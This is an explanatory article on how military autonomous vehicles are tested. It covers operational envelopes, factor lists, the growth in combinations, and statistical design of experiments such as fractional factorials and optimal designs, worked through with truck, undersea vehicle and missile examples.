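# Designed Experiments, Combinatorial Testing and Scenario Search for Military Autonomous Systems

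## How military systems are tested and what autonomy changes

Test and evaluation is the part of weapons development in which engineers and troops try out a system and judge from the results whether it works. An autonomous vehicle, such as a driverless truck, an unmanned boat or a drone that flies its own route, may meet thousands of combinations of weather, terrain, targets and enemy action. The budget pays for only a small number of live trials, so testers have to choose which combinations to try.

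Testers have four main families of methods for making that choice. Design of experiments comes from statistics and lets them estimate how each condition affects performance. Covering arrays come from software testing and guarantee that every small combination of conditions is tested at least once. Space-filling designs spread simulated trials evenly over the range of conditions. Testers then use the results to build a surrogate model, a statistical approximation that needs less computing than the simulation, and predict the results of trials they did not run. In adaptive search, testers use the results of earlier trials to choose each new one.

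### Developmental and operational testing

The US military tests a new system for two purposes. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system, so that contractors and government testers can find faults and the engineers can fix them. Operational testing comes later, to find out whether the system does its job in the hands of ordinary troops. *Title 10* of the U.S. Code defines operational test and evaluation as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" of whether equipment is effective and suitable for typical military users, together with the evaluation of the results. In developmental testing, for example, a company driver might carefully drive a prototype truck around a track. A transport platoon of soldiers with average training might then take the same truck on a night resupply run, while someone jams the radio, as part of operational testing.

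The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, lists live-fire testing as a third kind in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). Live-fire testing examines how well a combat-ready system survives attack and how lethal it is. GAO also notes that department policy encourages developmental and operational testers to plan together and share data, so their work is less separate than the definitions suggest.

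The military services run their own operational tests through bodies such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, which refers to both the person and the office) oversees them. The President appoints the Director with the Senate's consent. Under Title 10, the Director monitors all operational testing in the department, is independent of the officials who buy weapons, and can take views straight to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval. The same law bars the Director from any responsibility for developmental testing beyond giving advice, and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees that work instead. The operational test plans of every major acquisition program also need DOT&E's approval, and the office has used this authority to press the services to design their tests statistically.

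DOT&E had 126 authorized civilian posts until May 2025, when Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, told it to shrink to 30. By that September the number had risen only to 45, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number of programs under its oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or ended. GAO concluded in a second report, also called *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), that the reorganization had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests, but it did not report a case of a faulty system going undetected. DOT&E used to post its annual reports to Congress publicly but now restricts them to people with a department-issued access card, as Military Times reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

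The Department of Defense has also been called the Department of War since September 2025, when an executive order, *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025) in the Federal Register, authorized the secondary title. The old name remains in the statutes, though the House passed a defense bill in July 2026 that would change it, according to AP's *House votes for Department of War renaming as part of an annual defense bill* (2026). Both names appear on current documents, sometimes from the same office. The research and engineering office's *Autonomous Systems* page (Department of War) uses the new name, while its main manual on the subject, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), uses the old one.

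### Live runs and simulated runs

A live trial of the truck uses resources that are hard to replace. It needs time on a test range, a closed area where the military can safely fire weapons, jam signals and crash vehicles. It also needs instruments, a recovery crew, safety observers and often other units to play friendly and enemy forces. There may be only a few trucks, because operational testers have traditionally used vehicles from a program's first small production batch, and the loss to the test from a wreck can exceed the price of the vehicle.

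Autonomy makes the safety problem worse. A soldier at the wheel can brake, but when the vehicle acts without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester, according to the Department of Defense guidebook. In practice, the test team needs another way to stop the vehicle and a wide empty area around it, and both requirements limit the conditions the team is willing to test. The guidebook also reports that test ranges have hardware and software built for older kinds of system and lack the tools to evaluate how autonomous systems behave and interact.

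Testers can run a great many simulated trials overnight, even if the truck crashes in every one, because each trial uses computer time rather than a real vehicle. However, simulations reproduce real conditions less faithfully than live trials do. The guidebook warns that a team may overestimate a system after testing it with ideal inputs, without the noise and delay of real hardware. Department policy therefore requires evidence that a simulation is valid, and accreditation for a specific use. A model that is good enough for studying brakes on wet gravel may not be good enough for studying cameras in fog. The evidence of validity has to come largely from live trials, so simulated testing still depends on the limited number of live trials available.

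How far to trust simulation for this purpose is not settled. The guidebook describes the benefits of simulation for very complex systems as enormous, but it also describes the tools for realistic simulated testing of autonomous systems as undeveloped or in their infancy. These statements are compatible if simulation works better for some parts of a vehicle than for others. Software that picks a route from a digital map gets much the same kind of input in a simulator as on the road, but a camera facing low sun through a muddy lens does not.

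### The vocabulary of a test

The methods share a few terms, which the driverless truck can illustrate. Suppose the testers want to know how quickly the truck can stop when an obstacle appears.

The *system under test* is whatever is being measured. Here it is the whole truck, but in another test it could be the brakes alone, or only the software that recognizes obstacles. The software version is part of the system, because each update makes the truck slightly different from the one tested earlier. According to the guidebook, updates may arrive weekly or even daily. For autonomous weapons, the department's Directive 3000.09 requires further testing of any changes made after the initial operational test, to show that they have not degraded critical safety features.

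A *factor* is a condition that the testers vary, such as the road surface. A *level* is one value of that factor, such as dry, wet or icy. The *response* is what they measure, here the stopping distance in meters. A *run* is one trial, live or simulated, with each factor set to one level. Braking once from 50 km/h on a wet road with a full load is one run, and repeating it with the same settings is a second run. Each new factor multiplies the number of possible combinations of levels, so testers need a method for choosing among them.

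An *interaction* is a case where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Some invented stopping distances show the idea:

| | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Empty truck | 30 m | 40 m |
| Full load | 34 m | 60 m |

The load adds 4 meters to the stopping distance on a dry road and 20 meters on a wet one. The difference between those two effects, 16 meters, measures the interaction. Suppose a team starts with an empty truck on a dry road, which stops in 30 meters, and changes one factor at a time. It finds that load adds 4 meters and water adds 10, so it predicts that a loaded truck on a wet road will stop in 44 meters. The true figure is 60. If the convoy keeps a gap of 50 meters, the team will wrongly conclude that the truck can stop within it. No number of repeat runs at the three tested settings would expose the mistake, because none of those settings combines a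 load with a wet road.

### Autonomy is not the same thing as machine learning

The guidebook distinguishes autonomy from AI, although people often use the terms interchangeably. Autonomy means that someone has delegated a task to a machine, which can then carry it out without external control. AI is one way to achieve autonomy. Machine learning is a narrower category than AI and covers software whose behavior comes from fitting to data rather than from explicit rules written by a programmer.

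Autonomy and machine learning can each exist without the other. The guidebook describes an autonomous ground vehicle that uses machine learning to interpret camera images but may plan its route with hand-written rules, and it notes that an autonomous system need not contain any machine learning. A patrol aircraft with a full crew, on the other hand, might carry a neural network that marks possible periscopes on an operator's screen. (A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, which a training procedure sets from examples.) The aircraft contains machine learning but is not autonomous in any useful sense, because people fly it and decide what to do about the marks.

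Autonomy and machine learning cause different problems for testers. Autonomy removes the person who controlled the system from moment to moment. When software is machine-learned, it has no readable rules, so nobody can inspect the code and work out what the camera software will do in a snowstorm unlike anything in its training data. Hand-written software can also be hard to understand. The guidebook mentions decision-making components that rely on deeply buried and undocumented criteria, and a tester is hardly better off with one of these than with a neural network.

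The measures also differ. A team can score an AI component by itself, for instance by the share of vehicles it recognizes in a set of pictures, but it has to score an autonomous system on the mission, such as whether the supplies arrived. The guidebook compares the AI to an aircraft's flight controls, which engineers test as a subsystem and then keep testing throughout the flight program because some faults appear only when everything runs together. An error in one stage, such as a late or noisy sensor reading, can grow as it passes through the later stages of interpreting, deciding and acting, so the whole system can fail even if each part passed its own tests.

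Autonomy also comes in degrees, and one vehicle can move between them in a single trip. A person may have to approve each decision, may watch and step in only when something goes wrong, or may have no part at all. The guidebook's ground vehicle drives itself on a clear road, but when it meets a construction crew, it pulls over and signals a remote operator to steer it through. Testers have to examine each mode, the handovers between them, and what happens when nobody answers the vehicle's call for help.

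### What the operator used to do

Test plans for crewed vehicles leave out much of what the crew does, because any competent driver can do it. If a dip in the road is flooded, a truck driver slows down, gets out to look, and perhaps turns back. If the navigation display shows the truck in the middle of a lake, the driver ignores it.

Wojton, Porter and colleagues (2019), in *Operational Testing of Systems with Autonomy*, a briefing from the Institute for Defense Analyses, explained why that omission used to be reasonable. An 18-year-old has already found a way through a vast number of complicated places. We don't need to test such a person separately on sand, snow and asphalt, because we are confident that the person has one general method of walking. We have no such grounds for confidence with a machine. A machine that succeeds on asphalt may be using a method that works only on asphalt,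 so it has to be tested on sand too.

When a capable operator is aboard, testers can leave out many unusual conditions because they assume the operator will notice them and compensate. Without the operator, each of those conditions becomes a candidate factor, which can increase the number of runs. The measured response also changes, because the system under test now includes the judgment the operator used to supply. For a truck, testers need to record its stopping distance, whether it correctly determined that it should stop, and whether it requested help when it should have.

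It is hard to write pass/fail criteria for judgment. According to the guidebook, military planners have always left much unstated when describing how a system will be used, because they could rely on people to infer the rest. For software, someone has to write those details down, and it is easy to get them wrong. One of the guidebook's examples is a robot arm that must pick up a tool without hitting anything. An engineer writes that the arm shall not contact objects and that it shall grasp the tool, which is itself an object. Listing the forbidden objects doesn't solve the problem, because the list will omit any that nobody anticipated. A tester given such requirements can run the test correctly and still not know whether the arm passed.

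Human operators are not always a reliable safeguard, however, so autonomy does not always remove one. The guidebook gives the example of missile defense, where the time to respond to an incoming missile can be so short that the operator cannot exercise real judgment and may either trust the machine blindly or refuse to trust it. In such cases, the machine's decisions needed testing even when a person was nominally in control.

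### Three questions for a test

According to the guidebook, testing should reveal the conditions in which a system performs well, those in which it is ineffective or unsafe, and those in which its performance remains uncertain. For someone planning runs, this aim divides into three more exact questions, and a set of runs that suits one question can be poorly suited to another.

To find out how well a system performs across conditions, testers estimate quantities such as the average stopping distance on wet roads and how much a full load adds to it, each with a margin of error. Stopping distance varies a little even when the conditions stay the same, so testers need enough runs, often including repeated ones, to separate a real effect from chance. Design of experiments provides methods for planning these runs. In simulation, space-filling designs and surrogate models serve a similar purpose.

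Testers may also want to know whether any combination of conditions makes the system fail. Averages are of little use for this, because a truck that stops well in 99 settings and fails to stop in the hundredth can still have an excellent average. The fault may appear only when the headlights are off, the road is wet and a second truck is transmitting on the same radio channel. Testers therefore want to try every such combination at least once, and repeating a run adds nothing if the fault appears every time the combination occurs. Covering arrays are designed for this purpose. They produce a list of failures or, if there are none, a record of which combinations the team has tried. They do not measure the truck's stopping distance.

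*Where does performance change?* The obstacle detector may work almost perfectly in light fog and hardly at all in slightly thicker fog. A commander would like to know where that drop occurs, to avoid sending the truck into fog too thick for the detector. Once testers know how the detector performs in clear air and dense fog, more runs in those conditions add little. Runs near the drop are more informative, but testers don't know beforehand where it is. They can find it with adaptive search, using earlier results to choose each new run. A team that tests this way can end up with a precise fog limit but almost no information about the effects of ice.

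## The operational envelope as a space of factors

Before testers can choose runs, they have to write down the range of conditions in which the vehicle must work, called its *operational envelope*. The term comes from aviation, where engineers draw the limits of flight as a closed curve on a chart, for example of speed against altitude.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *DEF STAN 00-970* (1999), a standard for military aircraft, calls for a separate operational envelope for each phase of a mission, such as terrain following, cruising or weapon delivery. These all lie within a wider service flight envelope, which depends on the aircraft's structure and aerodynamics rather than the mission's requirements. The same distinction applies to underwater vehicles. A vehicle's hull may withstand a depth of 300 meters although its mission never takes it below 80 meters, and testers will then spend most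 of their runs shallower than that.

Engineers can calculate the depth at which a hull collapses, but usually not how much scrap metal on the seabed will cause the vehicle to miss a mine. According to the Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems, machine-learned components may have no underlying physics model that consistently predicts their outputs, so testers need comprehensive trials of the whole system. For these components, an envelope written before testing describes only what the navy needs, because nobody yet knows whether the vehicle can deliver it.

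The guidebook is unclear on this point because it defines *coverage* in two ways, first as the range of input conditions under which the system is "understood" and then as the conditions in which the system is expected to perform. Those two ranges coincide only after testing has gone well. It is clearer to use "envelope" for the conditions in which the vehicle has to work and "coverage" for how much of the envelope the tests have sampled. Programmers also use the term *code coverage* for the share of a program's source code that runs during a test, but tests in one calm bay could run every line of the search software without showing how it performs in rough water.

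Developers of self-driving cars use a similar concept, the *operational design domain*. SAE International, the engineering society that publishes the standard levels of driving automation, uses the term for the conditions in which designers intend a driving system to function, such as types of road, weather and times of day. An operational design domain can list the same conditions as an operational envelope, but a robotaxi company chooses its own domain. If its cars drive badly in snow, it can exclude snow and suspend service when snow falls. A navy derives its envelope from the mission, so if the enemy has mined a strait with strong currents, the envelope must include strong currents.

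A highly automated car that reaches the limit of its domain should be able to stop somewhere fairly safe, but an undersea vehicle may have no comparable option, because it drifts if it stops and may reveal itself if it surfaces. Its testers therefore have good reason to run it outside the envelope sometimes and see what it does.

Neither concept determines which runs a team should make. An envelope that includes "currents up to 1.5 knots" contains infinitely many current speeds, and the testers have to choose a few.

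### From the mission to a list of factors

A hypothetical battery-powered undersea vehicle must search one square kilometer of seabed for mines and return to a recovery point without anyone steering it. Testers lay dummy mines in known places and see how well it performs.

They begin by splitting the mission into tasks. The vehicle has to reach the area, follow parallel tracks across it, tell mines from rocks and scrap, avoid collisions, judge from its battery level when it must turn back, and find the recovery point. This helps because different conditions interfere with different tasks. For example, rocks make mines harder to recognize, and a current drains the battery.

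Each task then needs a measurable response. For the search, the team might record the share of dummy mines found and the number of false alarms. For the return, recording the vehicle's remaining charge shows how close the mission came to failing, whereas recording only whether it came back would score an arrival with 2% charge the same as one with 40%.

Next the testers ask what could change any of these measurements. Sonar engineers, battery engineers and experienced navy crews will give different answers, so the team needs to ask all of them. The list is nearly always too long to test in full, so the team has to decide how to treat each entry.

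A test team can *control* a factor by setting it to a chosen level in each run. It can also hold a factor constant, such as by using the same sonar and software version throughout. This removes a source of variation and requires no extra runs, but the results then apply only to that one value. If every trial takes place in the open sea, the team cannot tell from the data how the vehicle will behave in a river mouth, where fresh water makes it less buoyant.

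The team cannot control some conditions, such as water temperature, but can record them in each run and use them afterwards to explain differences in the results. This works poorly if a recorded factor hardly changes during the trials or always changes together with a controlled one. If the water was cold on every rough day, the team cannot separate the effect of the cold from that of the waves.

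Suppose the team decides to control ten factors, each at two levels:

| Factor | First level | Second level | How the team sets it at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water depth | 20 m | 80 m | Chooses the site |
| Seabed | Flat sand | Rock | Chooses the site |
| Current | 0.2 knots | 1.5 knots | Chooses the hour of the tide |
| Sea state | Calm | Rough | Waits for the weather |
| Seabed clutter | Few false objects | Many false objects | Lays drums and scrap |
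| Surface traffic | None | Busy | Hires boats |
| Acoustic jamming | Off | On | Switches on a noise source |
| Second vehicle | Absent | Present | Launches it or keeps it aboard |
| Ordered search speed | 3 knots | 5 knots | Changes the mission plan |
| Starting charge | 70% | 100% | Charges the battery |

Acoustic jamming is on the list because the vehicle and its support ship communicate by sound, which an enemy can drown out with noise. They use sound because radio waves travel only a short way through seawater. An enemy who changes tactics in response to the vehicle is harder to describe than a noise source that is either on or off.

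### Kinds of factor and the choice of levels

Depth, current, speed and charge are *continuous* factors, because they can take any value within a range. With results at 3 knots and 5 knots, the team can estimate performance at 4 knots if it assumes that performance changes steadily between the two. It cannot check that assumption with only two levels. The vehicle might search best at 4 knots and equally badly at 3 and 5, and the results would then suggest that speed makes no difference. The team needs at least one more level to detect a curve like this.

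Seabed type is a *categorical* factor, meaning its levels are separate kinds rather than points on a scale. Results from sand and rock give the team no basis for estimating performance on mud. If the vehicle must operate on mud, the team has to add mud as a third level.

Some factors are also much harder to change than others. A technician can enter a new search speed in a minute, but a change of depth or seabed means moving the ship, its crew and the dummy mines to another site. The four combinations of depth and seabed need four sites. Suppose the team plans sixteen runs, four at each site. A random order would require twelve moves on average, while finishing all the runs at one site before moving to the next would require only three. Most teams would group the runs by site, and they would have to allow for the grouping in their analysis. For example, if the sonar develops a small fault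 during the week at a rocky site, the system will appear to perform worse on rock than it really does.

The levels of a continuous factor should normally be far enough apart for any effect to stand out, but still inside the envelope. Comparing currents of 0.2 and 0.3 knots would probably show no difference, even if current matters a great deal. Testing a 5-knot vehicle in an 8-knot current would teach the team nothing new, because a simple calculation already shows that the current would sweep the vehicle away.

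Testers can also describe a factor at the wrong level of detail. The guidebook says that good coverage is harder to achieve when input variables are identified "at too high or too low of a degree or level". Classifying weather only as good or bad is too broad, because fog and high waves both count as bad but interfere with different tasks. Raindrop diameter would be too fine for almost any purpose.

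Finally, some combinations cannot occur. Every combination of the ten factors in the table is possible, but suppose the team adds two more factors, ice cover and a satellite position fix halfway through the mission. The vehicle has to surface to receive the satellite signal, and it cannot surface through solid ice. Twelve two-level factors give 4,096 combinations, of which 1,024 include both ice and a fix, so 3,072 remain. The team can list the forbidden pair and exclude it from the plan, or merge the two factors into one with three levels: open water with a fix, open water without one, and ice without one.

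Testers should call a combination of conditions impossible only if it cannot physically occur. A range safety officer may forbid a run in rough water with busy traffic, and a port authority may forbid jamming near a harbor, but both situations could still occur in a war. Leaving them out of live trials is often right, but the trials then provide no direct evidence of how the system would perform in them.

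### Counting the combinations

Each two-level factor doubles the number of combinations, so ten factors give 2¹⁰, or 1,024. At two missions a day, a team would need 512 days at sea to try each combination once. A navy could in principle pay for that, but the software would change many times before the last mission.

Ten more factors take the total to 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. If each of the twenty factors has four levels instead of two, the total is 4²⁰:

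4²⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776

That is about 1.1 trillion. A simulator that completed one mission every second would take almost 35,000 years to run them all. Ten thousand simulators in parallel would still take about three and a half years.

Twenty is a realistic number of factors. The guidebook groups the conditions an autonomous system may meet into families. Its examples of weather factors are temperature, pressure, humidity, cloud, precipitation, illumination, wind, currents, sun angle and visibility. Terrain includes vegetation, structures, elevation, obstacles, surface composition and hardness, snow and ice, colors, and how the ground absorbs or loses heat. Background and clutter include vehicles, pedestrians, wildlife, bystanders, intruders, friendly forces not taking part, and other users of the radio spectrum. The guidebook is less specific about the last two families, threats and teammates.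 Threats may add "a myriad" of factors, and the number of teammates may vary from none to many, with different roles and communication needs.

The guidebook concludes from this list that the possible conditions and scenarios could easily number in the billions to trillions. It doesn't show a calculation, but the range is easy to reproduce. The weather, terrain and clutter families together contain 25 entries. At three levels per entry, they give 3²⁵, or about 850 billion combinations, not counting enemy or teammate factors.

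This number is not a count of the ways a vehicle can behave. It includes impossible combinations, such as a high sun angle at midnight, and many that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the color of the seabed for a sonar. It also depends on how finely the team divided each factor. Still, a team would have to remove almost all the combinations to make exhaustive live testing feasible. With 25 factors at two levels, it could discard 99% of them and still have more than 300,000 left.

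Tate (2019), in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, a briefing from the Institute for Defense Analyses, argued that teaming with humans "explodes" both the set of factors and the number of states the system can be in. If an operator on the support ship can redirect the undersea vehicle, the operator's training, workload and trust in the machine all become candidate factors. Tate also asserted that assuring a system that works with people in real time takes more sophisticated arguments than assuring a fully autonomous one. He offered this as a claim rather than a finding, but it is consistent with the growth in factors and states.

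Test adequacy depends only partly on how many combinations a team has tried. The guidebook distinguishes the quantity of test points from their quality, meaning how realistic each one is. A mission over "many false objects" adds little if the objects are identical oil drums that would not be mistaken for mines on sonar.

### Cases that fit the factor space badly

A table of factors describes each run by one setting per factor, but conditions often change during a run. Two missions with busy traffic and acoustic jamming, for example, can have the same entries in the table and end differently. In one, a ship passes overhead, and ten minutes later the jamming cuts the link. In the other, the jamming starts first, the vehicle surfaces to call for help by radio, and the ship hits it.

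According to the guidebook, differences in timing, distance, frequency and quantity are in effect different inputs. A team can often fit them into the factor space by replacing "jamming on or off" with the minute at which jamming begins, or by treating several complete sequences of events as levels of a categorical factor. This works for a handful of events, but four events can occur in 24 different orders and eight in 40,320, even ignoring the gaps between them, so a team has to choose which sequences to include in the plan.

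A factor that nobody listed is a more serious problem. In some seas a layer of warm water lies on top of colder water, and the boundary between them bends sound. The ten factors in the table do not include this layering. If it stops the sonar from reaching part of the seabed, the team could run all 1,024 combinations in well-mixed water and find no sign of the fault. Tate argued that testers of autonomous systems cannot rely solely on design of experiments, partly because they do not know what all the factors are. The same objection applies to every method that starts from a list of factors.

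Testers have some protection against a missing factor if it varies during the trials. Two runs at the same settings will then give unexpectedly different results, and the team can look for the cause in the data it recorded. Repeated runs and broad recording are therefore useful even when they add no new combinations. Neither helps if the missing factor stayed constant, and both can mislead if it changed along with a listed factor.

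Levels can also be too coarse, even when the list of factors is complete. Suppose the vehicle works normally without jamming. Under continuous jamming, it detects the lost link and switches to a plan for finishing alone. Under intermittent jamming, it keeps receiving fragments of messages, waits for each one to be repeated, and runs down its battery. Tests with no jamming and with continuous jamming would both succeed. Adding intermittent jamming as a third level raises the total only from 1,024 combinations to 1,536, but the team would need to suspect the problem to know which factor needed the extra level. Giving all ten factors four levels would raise the total to more than a million. The guidebook warns that coverage is harder to achieve when performance is sensitive to small changes in conditions. Tate went further, arguing that testers of autonomy cannot assume smooth behavior between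 tested points.

The mission may change after the vehicle enters service. One example in the guidebook is the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for static targets such as buildings. Aircrews later needed to hit moving vehicles and worked out techniques for doing so with the same bomb. The target's speed, previously constant at zero, became a factor. Because an autonomous system has no crew aboard, testers would have to do most of the work of proving such a technique. The guidebook's other examples include a surveillance aircraft that navigates by GPS and must now fly where an enemy blocks the signal, and a ground vehicle built for American roads that has to drive on the left in Britain.

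Earlier results remain useful after such a change, but they all lie in one part of the enlarged space. If the undersea vehicle's new mission adds a two-level factor, the total rises to 2,048 combinations, and none of the earlier runs falls in the new half. Such a change may also come before the system enters service. *The Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Autonomous Systems (IAS)*, written by Figueiredo, Cook and Biggs at the defense company QinetiQ, warned that ideas about how to use a system may still be developing during its acceptance trials, so there may be "no stable baseline". The vehicle changes as well. The Department of Defense's *TE of AIES Guidebook* (2025), on AI-enabled systems, lists the rapid pace of configuration changes among the factors that undermine a team's ability to generalize from particular tests.

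An autonomous vehicle can also choose some of its own conditions. The guidebook on autonomous systems uses a sample undersea vehicle to explain how its decisions affect what it observes next. The team in the example might set a current of 1.5 knots by picking the hour of the tide, but the vehicle might then descend close to the seabed, where the water moves more slowly. A second software version might stay higher and face the full current, so the two versions would meet different conditions in the same test.

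For comparing versions, it is safer to define factors by what the team sets before launch, count an abandoned search as one that found no mines, and record the conditions the vehicle met to help explain the score. Sorting the results by those conditions would be a mistake. A version that turns back whenever the current is strong, for example, will have few records of searching in strong currents, all from its easiest days, so its average there may look excellent. To test how the recognition software handles a particular condition, the team can take the choice of route away from the vehicle and feed the software sonar images recorded in that condition.

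## Statistical design of experiments

Design of experiments is the oldest of the four families of methods for picking runs once a team has listed its factors and levels. Ronald Fisher, a British statistician, developed much of it in the 1920s for farm trials, in which every run took a growing season and the soil varied from plot to plot. A team using it writes an equation for how the factors affect the response, then picks runs that will let it estimate the equation's coefficients precisely.

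### Varying several factors at once

Changing one factor at a time led the truck's testers to predict a stopping distance of 44 meters when the true figure was 60. A training example in DOT&E's *Appendices to the Test Science Roadmap* (2013) shows a larger error. A team fires sixteen air-to-ground missiles, eight of a new type and eight of an old one, at two ranges, two altitudes and two airspeeds. It tries each combination once and measures how far the missile lands from the target. Averaging over missile type and altitude leaves four figures (DOT&E states no unit):

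| | Short range | Long range |
|---|---|---|
| Lower airspeed | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Higher airspeed | 9.1 | 40.8 |

A team that started from the slow, short-range shot and changed one factor at a time would find that extra range and extra speed each reduce the miss slightly. It would predict a miss of 7.7 for a fast, long-range shot, but the actual average is 40.8.

Varying the factors together also saves runs. Eight of the sixteen shots are at long range and eight at short range, and the same sixteen split evenly by airspeed, altitude and missile type. A team changing one factor at a time would need five settings, the baseline and one for each factor. To compare eight shots with eight for every factor, it would have to fire eight missiles at each setting, or forty in all.

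### The regression model

To turn such results into estimates, analysts code the two levels of each factor as −1 and +1 and fit a *regression model*, an equation that predicts the response from the factors. With two factors it is:

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂ + e

Here y is the response and b₀ is its overall average. The coefficients b₁ and b₂ give the *main effects*, meaning how the response changes with each factor on average over the other. The coefficient b₁₂ gives the interaction, and e is random variation from run to run. Software chooses the coefficients that make the squared gaps between the equation and the data as small as possible in total. For the missiles, with R for range and S for airspeed, the result is:

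miss = 17.8 + 7.6R + 7.2S + 8.3RS

For a fast, long-range shot, R and S are both +1 and the terms add up to about 41. For a slow, short-range shot, both are −1, so their product is +1 and the total is about 11.

A model with more factors has one main effect for each factor and one interaction for each pair. The undersea vehicle test had 10 factors, so its model has one average, 10 main effects and 45 two-factor interactions, or 56 coefficients. The team needs at least 56 different runs to estimate them all, and more to measure how precise the estimates are.

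Analysts usually report a *p-value* for each effect, which is the probability that chance alone would produce an apparent effect at least as large if the true effect were zero. In the missile test it was 0.004 for the interaction of range and airspeed, and 0.69 for the difference between the two missiles. DOT&E concluded that the test could not distinguish the missiles, which does not mean they are equally accurate. The new missile's average miss was 1.4 smaller, but a 95% confidence interval calculated from the same data runs from about 10 in favor of the new missile to about 7 in favor of the old one. (Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in 95% of repeated tests.) Sixteen shots were enough to detect a very large interaction but too few to determine which missile is more accurate.

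Teams can lose much of the benefit of a good design by analyzing the results poorly. *Taking the Next Step*, an Institute for Defense Analyses article by Lillard and Freeman, criticizes testers who vary all the important conditions and then report a single average. In its example, a team tested a system that tracks a moving target, varying the target's size and speed and the time of day over 168 trials. Separate averages for large targets, fast targets and night trials suggested that the system succeeded more than 75% of the time in every condition, but a regression model showed that it performed very badly against large, fast targets at night. Each trial was scored pass or fail, so the analysts used *logistic regression*, which fits a linear equation to the logarithm of the odds of success and so keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1.

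### Fractional designs and aliasing

A *full factorial* design contains every combination of levels, which for the undersea vehicle means 1,024 runs. These would let the team estimate 1,024 coefficients: the 56 in its model and 968 interactions among three or more factors. Testers usually expect the 968 to be small, because factors seem seldom to matter in threes or fours without also mattering singly or in pairs. If they are right, the team can skip most of the runs by using a *fractional factorial* design, a carefully chosen part of the full one. Before software could generate fractions, statisticians published catalogues of them, such as Connor and Young's *Fractional Factorial Designs for Experiments With Factors at Two and Three Levels* (1961), produced for the US National Bureau of Standards.

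The price of using a fraction is *aliasing*. Two effects are aliases if the design gives the team no way to tell them apart. Suppose the team testing the truck wants to add day and night to load and road surface but still has only four runs. It uses the earlier four settings and assigns the light like this:

| Load | Road | Light | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Dry | Night | 30 m |
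| Full | Dry | Day | 34 m |
| Empty | Wet | Day | 40 m |
| Full | Wet | Night | 60 m |

Each condition appears twice, so the plan looks balanced. The stopping distances are the same as before, and darkness has no effect on them. But they average 45 meters at night and 37 by day, so the team wrongly concludes that darkness adds 8 meters. The difference comes from the interaction of load and water, because one night run has neither and the other has both. No analysis of these four results can reveal the mistake, but the team could have seen the risk by examining the plan before the test.

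Statisticians grade fractions by *resolution*, written in Roman numerals. In a resolution III design, such as the truck's, main effects are aliases of two-factor interactions. In a resolution IV design, no main effect is an alias of a two-factor interaction, but some two-factor interactions are aliases of each other. In a resolution V design, main effects and two-factor interactions have only interactions of three or more factors as aliases. The resolution comes from the rule that builds the fraction. In the truck's four runs, the codes for load, road and light always multiply to +1. The resolution is the number of factors in the shortest such product, which here is three. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025), a university lecture, describes a floor-wax experiment with five factors in eight runs instead of 32, in which every main effect has at least one two-factor interaction as an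 alias.

For ten factors, Minitab's *Available 2-level factorial designs*, a reference table from a statistics software company, offers these choices, shown here with the undersea vehicle's time at sea at two missions a day:

| Runs | Days at sea | Resolution | What the team can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | III | Main effects, if no factors interact |
| 32 or 64 | 16 or 32 | IV | Main effects, but not all interactions separately |
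| 128 | 64 | V | All 56 coefficients, if higher interactions are negligible |
| 1,024 | 512 | Full | Every effect and interaction |

Estimating 56 coefficients with 128 runs takes a lot of testing, and *Creating clear designs*, an article on choosing fractions, acknowledges that resolution V designs often require more runs than a team can manage. SAS's *The FACTEX Procedure*, a software manual, suggests starting with a smaller resolution IV design. If a group of aliased interactions seems to matter, the team can make further runs to find out which of them is responsible. The undersea team might run 32 missions in 16 days, find that only four factors have much effect, and concentrate later missions on those. This works well in developmental testing, where the schedule has room for another round. An operational test often has a fixed slot on a range, and the team may have to leave without learning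 which interaction is responsible.

Other fractions come closer to the minimum of 56 runs, but they leave little margin for lost runs. Stat-Ease's *Randomized Factorial Designs*, another software guide, describes minimum-run resolution IV designs that drop to resolution III if even one result is missing, so the default option adds two spare runs. A team testing an unmanned vehicle at sea should expect to lose more than two runs to weather, dead batteries and lost vehicles.

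### Optimal designs

Standard fractions come in fixed sizes and assume that every combination is possible. A team can instead use software to generate an *optimal design* if it can run 70 missions, has a factor with three levels, or must exclude a combination such as ice cover with a satellite fix.

The team specifies its model, the number of runs and any forbidden combinations. The model and a set of runs define a table of numbers, X, with one row per run and one column per coefficient. The uncertainty in the estimated coefficients is σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, where σ² is the variance of the random variation between runs. Only σ² depends on how the vehicle behaves, so software can compare designs before any trials at sea. A *D-optimal* design maximizes the determinant of XᵀX, which minimizes the joint uncertainty in all the coefficients. Other criteria minimize the average or the worst uncertainty in the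 model's predictions. A typical program begins with a random set of runs, changes one setting at a time, keeps each change that improves the criterion, and stops when no change helps. It repeats this from many random starts because a single search can stop at a design that isn't the best one.

With 70 missions and 56 coefficients, the undersea team would have 14 degrees of freedom left for estimating random variation. The coefficient estimates would usually be partially correlated, rather than uncorrelated or completely aliased, so Lillard and Freeman recommend checking a table of the correlations between estimates before accepting a design.

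An "optimal" design is best for the model the team specified. A D-optimal design for a model with only main effects and two-factor interactions puts every run at the extremes, because distant settings give the most precise slopes. Such a design cannot detect curvature, so a team that expects it has to add squared terms to the model and intermediate levels to the runs. The *central composite design*, a standard arrangement, combines the corners of a factorial with runs at the center and along each axis. DOT&E describes a test of how vulnerable a cargo ship is to mines, with a practical limit of 15 to 30 runs. The planners compared designs of 8 to 36 runs for three factors and chose a central composite design, partly because it provided five distances from the mine.

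### Random order, repeats and blocks

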